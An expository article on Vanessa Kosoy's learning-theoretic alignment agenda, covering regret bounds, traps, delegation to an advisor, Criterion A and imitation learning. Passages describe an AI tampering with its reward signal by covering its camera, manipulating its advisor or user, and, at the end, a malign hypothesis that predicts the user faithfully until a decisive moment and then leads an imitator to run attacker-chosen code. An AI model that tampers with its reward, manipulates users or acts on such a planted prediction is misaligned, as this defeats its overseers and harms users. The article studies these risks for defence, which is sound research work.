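# Alignment protocols defined by low regret relative to a user's utility: from imitation to PreDCA

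## Regret and the idea of an agent aligned with its user

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial agents that act on the goals of the people they serve. The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy first set out a research programme on this problem, the learning-theoretic agenda, in 2018 and restated it in 2023. The agenda defines alignment in terms of regret, which is the value an agent loses compared with some better policy. An AI counts as aligned with its user when its regret, measured by the user's own utility function, has been proved to be small. Kosoy and others have proposed several designs, or protocols, that might meet this standard. In some of them the AI hands risky actions to the user, or imitates the user and improves on the imitation within limits. In a more recent one, which Kosoy first called PreDCA and later, in a revised form, physicalist superimitation, the AI has to work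 out from a model of the world who its user is and what that user wants.

The wider aim, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, a researcher could model an AI together with its user and prove, within the model, that the design is aligned. The proof would still depend on the model's assumptions, which could be wrong. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Even so, a short list of explicit assumptions is easier to check than a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may hide an unstated assumption. Kosoy also argues that experiments without a theory behind them give little reason for confidence about larger systems and unfamiliar settings.

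In the 2018 statement, Kosoy already treated a proved bound on regret as a kind of alignment guarantee. She takes a similar view in the 2023 statement, but it is mostly about unsolved problems in the theory of agents, and she treats any particular protocol as secondary to them. Kosoy was optimistic about the direction and wrote that most of the work still lay ahead.

### Policies, environments and discounted value

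The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. An agent and an environment interact in steps numbered from 0. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on that state and action. If there are finitely many states and actions, this is a finite Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after each possible history.

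Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, attaches to every state a reward between 0 and 1 and defines the utility of an infinite history with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … as

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The time discount γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the powers of γ add up to 1/(1 − γ), the factor 1 − γ normalises the sum so that a history with reward 1 at every step has utility 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the expected utility of the histories the two produce together.

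The discount also determines how far ahead the agent has to plan, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The first ten steps account for about 9.6% of the total weight at γ = 0.99, about 1% at γ = 0.999, and about 0.1% at γ = 0.9999. Events in the opening steps that have no lasting consequences therefore matter less as γ approaches 1.

A learning agent does not know which environment it is in. In the Bayesian treatment, it starts with a set of hypotheses, each a possible environment, and a prior that assigns a probability to each. It then updates these probabilities from its observations using Bayes' rule. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. This is a strong assumption because the real world contains the agent's own computer and is more complicated than anything that computer can simulate. The basic results still depend on it, but infra-Bayesianism, a later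 branch of the theory, tries to do without it.

### Regret, and what it means for regret to vanish

Let V*(μ) be the highest value that any policy can reach in the environment μ. The regret of π in μ is the shortfall

Reg(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ).

With normalised utility, regret always lies between 0 and 1. The comparator, the policy against which regret is measured, is optimal for μ from the first step, as if chosen with advance knowledge of the environment. Regret therefore includes the utility an agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in.

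A small example shows why this loss can be negligible. Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers at every step. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. It pulls lever A once, then stays with A if it gets a reward of 1 and otherwise switches to B forever. In the worse case it loses a single reward, so its regret is at most 1 − γ, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

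In learning theory, a class of environments is learnable if there is a way of choosing a policy for each discount factor γ such that, in every environment of the class, normalised regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. Dividing normalised regret by 1 − γ gives the total discounted reward lost, so the condition is equivalent to this total growing more slowly than the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call such regret sublinear.

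The limit is taken as γ approaches 1, not as time goes to infinity. An agent that behaves terribly for a million steps and perfectly ever after is optimal in the limit of time, but at γ = 0.99 it has lost nearly all the discounted utility it could have earned. Taking the limit in γ involves comparing whole lifetimes, including early mistakes. The policy can be different for each γ. This is true of the algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper, so its designer has to choose a planning horizon before running it.

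Regret in each environment separately is a stricter measure than Bayesian regret, which is the average of Reg(π, μ) over the prior. A policy can have low Bayesian regret and still fail completely in an environment with low prior probability. However, because regret is never negative, the regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior probability. With a uniform prior over N hypotheses, this bound is N times the Bayesian regret, so a Bayesian regret of 0.02 over ten hypotheses guarantees a regret of at most 0.2 in each. Kosoy uses this step to turn an average bound into a worst-case one. For large hypothesis classes, the resulting guarantee becomes weak or vacuous.

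A Bayes-optimal policy, one that maximises expected value over the prior, has the lowest possible Bayesian regret, but that regret may still be high. For example, an agent whose prior leaves a serious chance that raising its left arm is fatal never raises the arm, so it never learns that doing so is harmless. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early post in the agenda, calls this failure "Bayesian paranoia".

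*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three reasons to want guarantees for each environment, even though a Bayes-optimal agent already does as well as possible on average. First, people live in one universe and not in an ensemble of them, so good average performance does not explain why an agent should do well here. Second, the paper identifies learning a fact with coming to behave optimally given that fact, which is what a per-environment bound expresses. The third reason is more tentative. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets, which suggests that some guarantee held well beyond the ancestral environment.

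### Traps

It is not always possible to guarantee low regret in every environment. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and its first action determines all its later rewards. In environment 1, action A leads to reward 0 forever and action B leads to reward 1 forever. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The two environments look identical until the agent acts.

Let p be the probability that the agent chooses A, and count rewards from the state it reaches after choosing. The best achievable value is 1 in both environments. The agent gets 1 − p in environment 1 and p in environment 2, so its regrets are p and 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. A higher γ made the lever problem easy, but it does not help here, because the reward is constant after the choice and the normalised value is therefore the same for every discount. If the reward of the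 starting state also enters the sum, the bound is γ/2, which tends to 1/2 as γ tends to 1.

The Bayesian view of the same case is no more encouraging. Under an even prior, every policy has a Bayesian regret of 1/2, so they are all Bayes-optimal, including one that tosses a coin. If the prior gives environment 1 a probability of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal choice is B, which has a Bayesian regret of 0.1 but a regret of 1 in environment 2.

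Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to the horizon. Normalised regret then stays above some fixed positive amount however close γ comes to 1. In the same paper, an action enters a trap if it lowers, in expectation, the best value achievable from a state in the limit as γ approaches 1. A terrible state that no policy could have avoided is therefore not a trap, since the comparator ends up there too.

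Whether there is a trap also depends on whether the agent is uncertain about which environment it is in or about a random event within a single environment. Suppose that, after the agent chooses, a fair coin inside the environment decides which action was the good one. There is now one environment instead of two, and every policy achieves its best possible value of 1/2, so every policy has zero regret. The agent's expected value is the same as under the even prior, but the comparator is no longer chosen with knowledge of which action is good.

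Traps rule out regret bounds for very general agents. The usual model of ideal intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, with more prior weight on the simpler ones. The two environments above are both computable, so neither AIXI nor any other agent can satisfy a regret bound over all of AIXI's hypotheses. One possible reaction is to give up such bounds and maximise expected value under a good prior, since an agent should not rule out a possibility merely because it prevents a theorem from holding. That leaves open where the good prior comes from. Maximising expected value may also be computationally infeasible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that once traps are allowed, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case, as far as anyone knows) for a small number of deterministic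 hypotheses.

Most of reinforcement learning theory avoids the difficulty. Some results assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the state after each one or treat the damage from earlier episodes as given when they compute regret for the current one. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for episodic regret in sufficiently general environments explore at random, and so eventually fall into every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the agent controls a spaceship or performs surgery. Six years later, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same complaint that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially rely on trying every behaviour. Both papers address this by letting the agent call on someone who already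 knows the dangers.

Learning can be slow even without traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an environment in which the agent types digits into a terminal and gets a reward only for the correct password of n bits. A wrong entry returns it to the start, so no mistake is permanent. The environment is simple by the usual measures. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, is about n bits, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in a number of steps proportional to n. But an agent that doesn't know it needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts. This rules out a regret bound that grows only moderately with those two measures, which one might naively have expected.

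### Measuring regret by the user's utility

So far the reward has been part of the environment. If the user's utility function replaces it, a bound on regret becomes a claim about alignment, because it means the AI loses little value by the user's own standards. Such a theorem would be trivial if the AI could read the utility function directly. In the protocols, it usually has to rely on evidence such as the user's actions, so the proof must cover every utility function that the hypotheses allow. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports an early result of this type. Its agent learns from an advisor and attains most of the value in the long-horizon limit if one hypothesis in its prior is true and the advisor behaves well enough. The post describes its assumption about the advisor as unrealistically strong.

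A regret bound protects the user only if the utility in the formula is close to the user's own. Suppose an AI has regret of at most ε for a stand-in utility W, while the user cares about U. If W and U never differ by more than δ on any history, the AI's regret for U is at most ε + 2δ, because replacing W with U can raise the comparator's value by δ and lower the AI's by δ. If they differ widely on even a few histories, low regret for W no longer guarantees low regret for U. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt can bring its regret to zero by covering its camera. The problem is worse with a more capable agent, which is more likely to find the histories on which W is high and U is low.

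Stating U is also difficult. In standard reinforcement learning, utility depends on what the agent observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* counts this among its main open problems.

The choice of comparator matters as much as the choice of utility. In the example with actions A and B, the user might be 90% confident that B is the good one but so clumsy that they would press B only 70% of the time. By the user's beliefs, the user acting alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. An AI that copies the user also has 0.66, while an AI that always presses B has 0.9. The table gives each AI's regret against three comparators, with expectations again taken by the user's beliefs.

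| Comparator | Comparator's value | Regret of the AI that presses B | Regret of the AI that copies the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for the true environment | 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Optimal policy given the user's knowledge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.24 |
| The user acting alone | 0.66 | −0.24 | 0 |

The optimal policy for the true environment is the most demanding comparator. If the environment contains traps, an AI cannot match this policy unless someone supplies the missing information. The optimal policy given the user's knowledge allows for what the user could not have known. It covers the whole future, so it includes learning from what the AI observes later. The user acting alone is a much weaker comparator. An AI can match it by leaving every decision to the user, which is safe by this measure but useless. A guarantee of doing no worse than the user is still worth having if stronger guarantees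 fail, for instance because the user's beliefs are too complicated for any of the AI's hypotheses to capture. In that case realizability fails for the user, rather than for the world as in the earlier examples.

### Criterion A

In 2023 Kosoy settled on a definition that corresponds to the optimal policy given the user's knowledge. Under Criterion A in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an AI is approximately aligned when it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's beliefs. In the notation above, if ζ is the user's prior and V measures value by the user's utility, the average of V(π, μ) over ζ must be close to the highest average any policy could reach.

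The argument for Criterion A starts with a user who has a utility function and beliefs and is deciding which AI to run. Running an AI is an action, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs. An AI that satisfies Criterion A is approximately the best choice by that measure.

An AI that starts from the user's beliefs can still become better informed than the user, because it can make observations the user hasn't. Suppose the AI in the example has a sensor that identifies the good button correctly 95% of the time. If it starts from the user's 90% confidence in B, a reading in favour of A lowers the probability of B to about 32%, and the AI presses A. It ends up following the sensor in every case, for an expected value of 0.95, against 0.9 without the sensor. An AI with the same sensor that starts out 99.9% sure of A gives B only about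 a 2% chance even after a reading in favour of B. It presses A whatever the reading, so by the user's beliefs its expected value is 0.1. The user would welcome this second AI only with some reason to think its starting beliefs were better informed, and that reason would itself be evidence that the user's beliefs can take into account.

Traps make the agent's prior especially important. In a learnable setting, agents with different reasonable priors eventually behave close to optimally, and the prior mainly affects how long they take. But when an action is irreversible, the agent has to decide whether to take it before data can correct its beliefs, so a difference in priors can permanently change the outcome. The AI might also settle on a hypothesis that fits everything observed so far but that the user would never have endorsed.

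Criterion A assumes that the user has a utility function and coherent beliefs. Many people object that humans have neither. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes a model in which people have more or less definite values. Similarly, astrophysicists use the sun's centre of mass without trouble, even though it is not perfectly well defined because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun. The analogy is a fair defence of approximation, but it does not establish that the approximation is good enough for an AI that optimises hard. For such an AI, the 2δ in the earlier bound could be large.

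A simpler drawback is that Criterion A gives no guarantee about the true environment when the user is wrong. If A is in fact the good button and there is no sensor, the aligned AI presses B, and the loss is permanent. This was still the best available choice by the user's beliefs, and no definition of alignment can supply knowledge that neither the user nor the AI has. But a protocol can ensure that the AI knows what the user knows, above all which actions to avoid, before it does anything irreversible.

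## Delegating risky actions to the user

People can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write down what makes it dangerous. A surgeon, for example, knows to avoid many mistakes that would be hard to describe in formal rules. An AI that needs this knowledge before it acts can get it by delegation. When it is unsure whether an action is safe, it lets the user choose and learns from the choice.

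Kosoy calls this delegative reinforcement learning, and proved a first theorem about it in 2017 and a more detailed one in 2019. Clouse had described the same arrangement in 1997 as "ask for help". Kosoy added a regret bound that allows for traps and does not divide the agent's life into episodes. To Kosoy's knowledge, no earlier author had proved such a bound for an agent that relies on human help or prior knowledge to avoid traps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2019) announced the 2019 paper for a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR conference.

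### The agent and its advisor

Kosoy calls the user the advisor. At each step the agent sees the current state and either takes one of finitely many actions or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor picks from the same set of actions, and the action affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the new state.

The agent knows the reward of every state, but not how actions change the state or how the advisor behaves. Each of its N hypotheses therefore consists of a set of transition probabilities and a policy for the advisor. The agent initially gives all N hypotheses equal probability, and Kosoy assumes that one of them is true.

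For a number ε between 0 and 1, an advisor is ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- There is an action that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, and the advisor takes it with probability greater than ε.

Each hypothesis must pair an environment with an advisor who is ε-sane in it. The agent therefore knows from the start that any action the advisor might take is safe, but it does not yet know which actions those are.

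An ε-sane user must have exactly zero probability of entering a trap, but the required probability of taking a good action, ε, can be just one in a thousand. In an environment without traps, even a user who picks actions at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε, and can lose a fixed fraction of the achievable reward however long the horizon. An agent that always delegates therefore avoids traps but may still have high regret.

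### When the agent delegates

The algorithm builds on posterior sampling, an established method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Kosoy's version draws a new hypothesis every T steps. The environment does not reset between these intervals. Each step within an interval goes as follows:

1. The agent looks up a long-run optimal action for the current state under the sampled hypothesis.
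2. It checks this action against every hypothesis it has not discarded. If the advisor in any of them would never take the action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 uses only the agent's hypotheses about the advisor, so it takes none of the advisor's time. If the agent discards the sampled hypothesis partway through an interval, then for the rest of that interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

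The threshold η lets the agent take an action despite a small chance that it is a trap. Suppose an action is a trap under only one hypothesis, which has a probability of one in a billion. Without the threshold, the agent would delegate every time it wanted to take that action, until it had ruled the hypothesis out completely.

### An example with one trap and two hypotheses

A machine has three buttons: A, B and Idle. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs. Idle pauses it for one step, with reward 0. One of the other two buttons keeps it running, or restarts it after a pause, and the other destroys it, making the reward 0 forever. Under hypothesis 1 the good button is A, and under hypothesis 2 it is B. Without help, no agent can have low regret under both hypotheses.

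Suppose the advisor knows which button is good but is lazy, and presses it only 10% of the time and Idle the other 90%. This advisor is ε-sane for ε = 0.05. An advisor acting alone in this way would keep the machine running in about a tenth of all steps, so the regret would be about 0.9.

Suppose the agent first samples hypothesis 1, which recommends A. Under hypothesis 2 the advisor never presses A, so the agent delegates. If the advisor presses Idle, the agent learns nothing, because both hypotheses give Idle the same probability. The agent keeps delegating until the advisor presses A or B. This takes ten delegations on average, nine of which leave the machine idle. If the advisor then presses A, the agent rules out hypothesis 2 and never has to delegate again.

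The agent can also lose up to T further steps if the hypothesis sampled for the current interval was wrong, because it then falls back on any safe action, possibly Idle, until the interval ends. With γ = 0.9999 and T = 10, the expected regret is still at most about 19 × 0.0001 = 0.0019.

### The regret bound

For suitable values of T and η, Kosoy proves that the agent's regret under each of the N hypotheses is less than

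C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and τ measures how much value a recoverable mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses. One such mistake lowers the normalised value by roughly (1 − γ)τ. The bound applies once γ is close enough to 1, where the threshold depends on the other quantities.

Since the bound goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, an agent with a sane advisor can learn a class of environments that no agent could learn alone. The total reward lost grows at most like the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows, with high probability, at most like the horizon to the power 1/4. On this scaling, an agent planning over a hundred million steps delegates about ten times as many actions as one planning over ten thousand.

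Halving the regret bound takes a horizon sixteen times as long, and doubling the number of hypotheses almost triples the bound. Even if C and all the factors other than N⁶ and 1 − γ were equal to 1, bringing the bound down to 0.1 with ten hypotheses would take a horizon of ten billion steps, which is more than 300 years at one step per second. Actual regret can be far below an upper bound, as it is for the agent with the three buttons. Still, the theorem is mainly evidence that low regret is possible in principle.

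This is less of a defect than it would be in an engineering paper because of how Kosoy works. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outside overview, calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first" and contrasts it with the common approach of taking a promising algorithm and trying to make it safe. Kosoy first states a criterion that would make an AI safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. The algorithm above mostly shows that its criterion can be met, and Kosoy would readily replace it with a better one.

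### How the proof works

In the proof, the agent's initial uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured as entropy, is ln N, so the agent can gain at most that much information in total. Kosoy shows that the agent gains information whenever it delegates, and also whenever it loses reward during an interval by following a wrong hypothesis. Because the total information is limited, neither can go on for long.

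When the check in step 2 makes the agent delegate an action, the advisor takes that action with probability greater than ε under the sampled hypothesis, but never takes it under some other surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have discarded them. Whether the advisor takes the action is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is true, and the expected gain in information is at least proportional to ηε. The expected number of delegations is then at most of the order of ln N / (ηε). In the example with the buttons, each delegation has one chance in ten of removing all the uncertainty, which is ln 2. The expected gain is 0.1 × ln 2, and dividing ln 2 by this gives the ten delegations found above.

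A similar argument applies to the intervals in which the agent samples a wrong hypothesis. If its policy would earn the same rewards whichever hypothesis were true, that policy is already as good as any for that interval. If the rewards would differ, the agent learns something about which hypothesis is true by observing them.

The agent can lose utility in two other ways. First, it may end an interval in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached. As long as it has avoided traps, it can recover, losing about (1 − γ)τ each time. About 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals matter, so the total loss is about τ/T. Second, the agent may discard the true hypothesis. It discards at most N − 1 hypotheses, each time with at most an η chance of discarding the true one, so the total risk is below ηN. To isolate this risk, Kosoy first analyses an imaginary agent that receives a signal revealing the true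 hypothesis just before it would discard that hypothesis. The imaginary agent never enters a trap, and the real agent behaves identically unless it discards the true hypothesis.

Adding the four losses gives a bound on the average regret over the hypotheses:

C × [ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) × (1/ε + |A|)].

The last term is the loss from delegation. Longer intervals reduce the loss from switching between policies but increase the losses within each interval. With a lower threshold, the agent is less likely to discard the true hypothesis but delegates more often. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4), which gives the exponent in the theorem. Multiplying the average by N then gives the bound for each hypothesis separately.

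### When the reward or the advisor becomes unreliable

An AI that can see its reward might tamper with the signal, like the cleaning robot that covers its own camera. An AI might also manipulate the advisor, whose actions would then stop being useful evidence. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, treats both cases as corrupt states.

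The advisor now must be sane only in uncorrupted states. In these states, it must never do anything that could lead to a corrupt state, and there must always be a nearly optimal action that is certain not to lead to one. The hypotheses must also agree about the reward wherever they agree that the state is uncorrupted. The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single state that has reward 0 and no exit. Corruption then becomes an ordinary trap, and the regret shrinks at the same rate as before. Such a robot would hesitate to cover its camera as long as, under at least one surviving hypothesis, the advisor never does so. It would delegate and see the advisor leave the camera alone.

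The theorem applies to environments with real traps. Michael Cohen, commenting on the 2017 post, suspected that it covers only ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proof discards unreachable states, perhaps leaving very few. But the proof discards only states that the agent cannot reach from its starting point. The destroyed machine in the example is reachable from the start, so it stays in the model even though there is no way back from it.

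### Learning the reward from the advisor's choices

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, which Kosoy introduced earlier in 2017, only the advisor knows the reward, so the agent has to infer it from the advisor's actions. The class of environments can be very general, and the set of hypotheses can be infinite as long as it is countable.

When the agent sees only the advisor's choices and not the rewards, the best action must also be the advisor's most likely one, because the agent cannot tell a rare good action from a rare mistake. This is a stricter requirement than when the agent sees rewards, since it can then recognise a good action that the advisor rarely takes.

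*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the condition using β, a measure of the advisor's rationality. If an action would lose a fraction L of the agent's lifetime value, the advisor must be at least about e^(βL) times as likely to take the best action as to take that one. β must also grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the number of steps in the horizon.

For example, suppose the advisor can choose an action that leads to a trap, one that wastes a single step, or one that earns a reward of 1. Let t = 1,000,000 and let β have the borderline value of t^(2/3) = 10,000. Entering the trap loses the whole lifetime's value, so the advisor may do it only with a probability of about e^(−10,000). The wasteful action loses a millionth of that value, so the good action has to be only about 1% more likely than the wasteful one. An advisor with such a slight preference for the good action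 earns about half of the achievable reward.

An agent that knows this much about the advisor, but not which action is which, has six hypotheses. It delegates on the order of t^(2/3) steps to the advisor, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on. This is about the expected number of observations, because detecting an edge of size δ takes on the order of 1/δ² trials, or about 10,000 for an edge of 1%. The agent spends roughly 1% of its lifetime learning and then earns the full reward.

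The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone only when the expected loss is below t^(−1/3)/β, so over t steps these losses add up to at most t^(2/3)/β. It also delegates about t^(2/3) times, losing about 1/β each time, for a total of about t^(2/3)/β. Both totals go to zero if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

One reader objected that an advisor of this kind always has some chance of entering the trap, so regret should grow in proportion to the horizon. Kosoy replied that the advisor's policy changes with t. An advisor with more at stake is more careful, and the chance of entering the trap goes to zero as t grows. The reply is mathematically correct, but it means the theorem applies to a sequence of increasingly careful advisors, and a real person's care may not increase at the required rate.

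The 2017 work also covers an advisor who does not know the true environment but has beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, the agent comes close to the policy that is best according to the advisor's beliefs. This is an early form of Kosoy's Criterion A.

Allowing for corruption requires an even stronger assumption, that the advisor acts as if the agent would do its worst from the moment the advisor becomes corrupted. Kosoy considers this much too strong, since by then the agent may have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

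The regret bound grows as the horizon to the power 2/3 when the agent infers the reward, and to the power 3/4 when it can see the reward. The slower growth in the first case depends on stronger assumptions about the advisor.

### Asking the user about values

A person's behaviour shows only the preferences they are able to act on. Kosoy gives the example of someone who is offered a $100 bet that they can beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and declines because they know they would lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov cannot tell from the refusal whether the person expects to lose, does not want the money, or objects to playing chess. It therefore cannot learn from this behaviour that it should accept the bet for them.

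Kosoy's first response, in 2018, was a protocol called learning by teaching, which relies on people often being able to recognise a good solution they could not have found. An operator acts on the world with advice from an advisor, and the AI can watch them work or take either one's place. Suppose the task is to match up the points of two networks so that all the connections agree, and the operator often fails. The AI may not be able to tell from the failures what the task is, but it can make several guesses, suggest the answer that each implies, and see which answer the operator accepts. Bad advice could do lasting harm to the operator, so the AI has to learn which kinds of advice are safe by watching the human advisor.

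Dialogic reinforcement learning, a later proposal, lets the AI ask the user questions directly. Kosoy described it in informal notes and did not prove a theorem about it. The AI asks its questions in a formal language that can express statements about its model of the world, including the user's values and how someone could mislead or manipulate the user. It might ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. Most users could not read such a question, so the AI adds an explanation in ordinary language. The user answers if they find the explanation convincing.

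Questions can themselves do harm, since their wording may manipulate the user or their explanation may misrepresent the formal question behind them. Kosoy uses quantilization to guard against manipulation. The AI samples from the best fraction of some ordinary distribution of questions instead of picking the single best one. This assumes that useful questions are much easier to find than harmful ones. For instance, if one question in a million is harmful and the AI samples from the best thousandth, at most one in a thousand of the questions it asks will be harmful. As the AI learns more about what manipulates the user, it can better avoid manipulative questions.

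To guard against misleading explanations, the AI can also argue against its own explanation, as in a debate. One difficulty, which Kosoy recognised, is that the AI may become certain of how the user will respond to a question but cannot rule out that a further rebuttal would change the user's mind.

The AI also needs a way to check whether it has understood the user. Kosoy suggests drawing questions at random from a fixed distribution and testing whether the AI can predict the user's answers. If it predicts a thousand in a row correctly, we can be 95% confident that it would be wrong on at most about 0.3% of questions from the same distribution. This bound requires no assumptions about how the user's mind works. However, it doesn't guarantee that the AI will be right about any particular unusual question, and the AI might misunderstand something important there.

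Another problem is that people change their minds, sometimes without new evidence. Kosoy models the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with the beliefs and values held at that moment. The AI should aim for an equilibrium among these players. In this model, coming to understand one's own values better differs from having them altered by someone else. By their current standards, users would welcome the better understanding and resist the alteration, and the AI has reason to do the same.

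All of this assumes that the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. A weaker AI might model the user poorly and still be powerful enough to do great damage. Kosoy therefore wanted a separate guarantee that the AI does no worse than a safe baseline, which led to the Hippocratic principle.

### The limits of delegation and Kosoy's reply

The bound for delegative reinforcement learning contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, which makes it weak for general-purpose learning. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, and for that many hypotheses the factor is a billion. In 2017 Kosoy showed that an infinite list of hypotheses is still learnable, but without a rate of convergence that holds for all of them. A bound based on some measure of the complexity of the whole class would be more useful, and Kosoy named this as a goal in 2018.

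The restriction to finitely many states also limits how realistic the assumption about traps can be. It is implausible that a user knows every trap in the physical world. Users might more plausibly avoid actions that are traps according to their own beliefs. The agent would then have to treat the user's beliefs as the state of the environment, and belief states generally do not form a finite MDP.

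Another limit is that the designer has to set T and η for a particular γ. An agent built for a horizon of ten thousand steps with a threshold of 0.1 may discard the true hypothesis after moderately misleading evidence and then enter a trap. This risk may be acceptable over that horizon, but if the agent runs for a million steps, it loses a hundred times as much total reward.

The user and the AI must also share a set of actions, and the user must be ready to act at any step, which is unrealistic if the system makes thousands of decisions a second. A block of steps could be treated as one action, but the bound grows with the number of actions, and with ten actions per step a block of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible courses of action. The theorem also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. In reality, users at least remember what they did, and handing over control may itself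 have side effects.

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, raised a deeper problem in discussion with Kosoy. People who act sensibly on their own may not do so in a situation that an AI has created. For example, an AI partway through building a nuclear reactor might hand control to someone who does not understand reactors and has no idea which actions are safe or what the AI was about to do. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a written record of their reasoning, which the AI would have to continue whenever it acted, though no theorem about delegation includes such a record. A careful person would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so an AI that had learned from such a person would write the explanation too. Taylor replied that this amounts to requiring transparency. Kosoy agreed that it could be seen that way, but argued that the AI would learn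 to be transparent from the advisor without a separate mechanism.

The most serious limit is the assumption that the user never enters a trap. Carrying on as usual can itself be a trap if a disaster is approaching and acting differently would prevent it. A user who satisfies the assumption would therefore already know how to avert every avoidable disaster. In 2017 Kosoy wrote that the assumption was unrealistic for humans and made the theorem unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes, which was the purpose of the research.

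Kosoy generally answers such objections by arguing that a theory of alignment has to develop by successive approximation. One starts with a grossly simplified model that captures some important part of the problem, solves it, and then relaxes its assumptions one at a time. The two theorems of 2017 illustrate this method and its trade-offs. Kosoy dropped the requirement that the best action be the advisor's most likely one, but had to let the agent see the reward and restrict the environment to finitely many states.

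The 2018 plan was to relax the assumption about traps by allowing a low but constant rate of corruption under the advisor's policy, and to require success only where the AI can achieve it without departing too far from that policy. Timeline-driven learning, a later proposal, makes weaker assumptions about the user. Relaxing assumptions one at a time is a reasonable way to do mathematics, and each resulting theorem shows that one assumption was not essential. But this doesn't guarantee that all the assumptions can be relaxed together, and a real user would violate several at once.

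## Imitating the user and asking when unsure

The delegation theorems guarantee near-optimal performance, but they require a user who never enters a trap. An imitator aims only to choose each action with the same probability as the user would, so its regret is measured against the user acting alone. A perfect imitator has zero regret by this measure, whatever the user's utility function, and it needs no model of the environment. It also has the same chance of causing a disaster as the user, even if that chance is one in a million.

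A real imitator can only predict what the user would do, so it may make small mistakes that the user would not. These can lead it into situations for which it has no examples, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Earlier researchers had proved limits on this effect, but according to Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, all the existing proofs assumed an environment that restarts after each episode.

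Ordinary errors become rarer as the imitator sees more data. A malign hypothesis is harder to deal with because it can predict the user perfectly for years and then make a wrong prediction at the most damaging moment.

### Why a simplicity prior may favour malign hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior (also known as the universal prior), a standard prior for an ideal predictor, may give a lot of weight to malign hypotheses. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, this prior covers all programs that output a string of symbols without any input, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, one discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each symbol.

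Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws. In some of these universes, intelligent life may evolve and come to control most of the resources. The inhabitants could work out that someone in another universe is making important decisions with a Solomonoff predictor, and that their own universe is one of its hypotheses. They could then make the part of their universe that serves as the program's output match the data the predictor is receiving. Their hypothesis would keep its weight as long as its predictions were correct. At a decisive moment they would output a false prediction, for instance that the user would now run a certain piece of code, and an AI imitating the user would run it.

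Some researchers call this an acausal attack, because no signal passes between the two universes. For the predictor, the attack amounts to a simulation hypothesis, in which the data come from a simulation that someone else controls.
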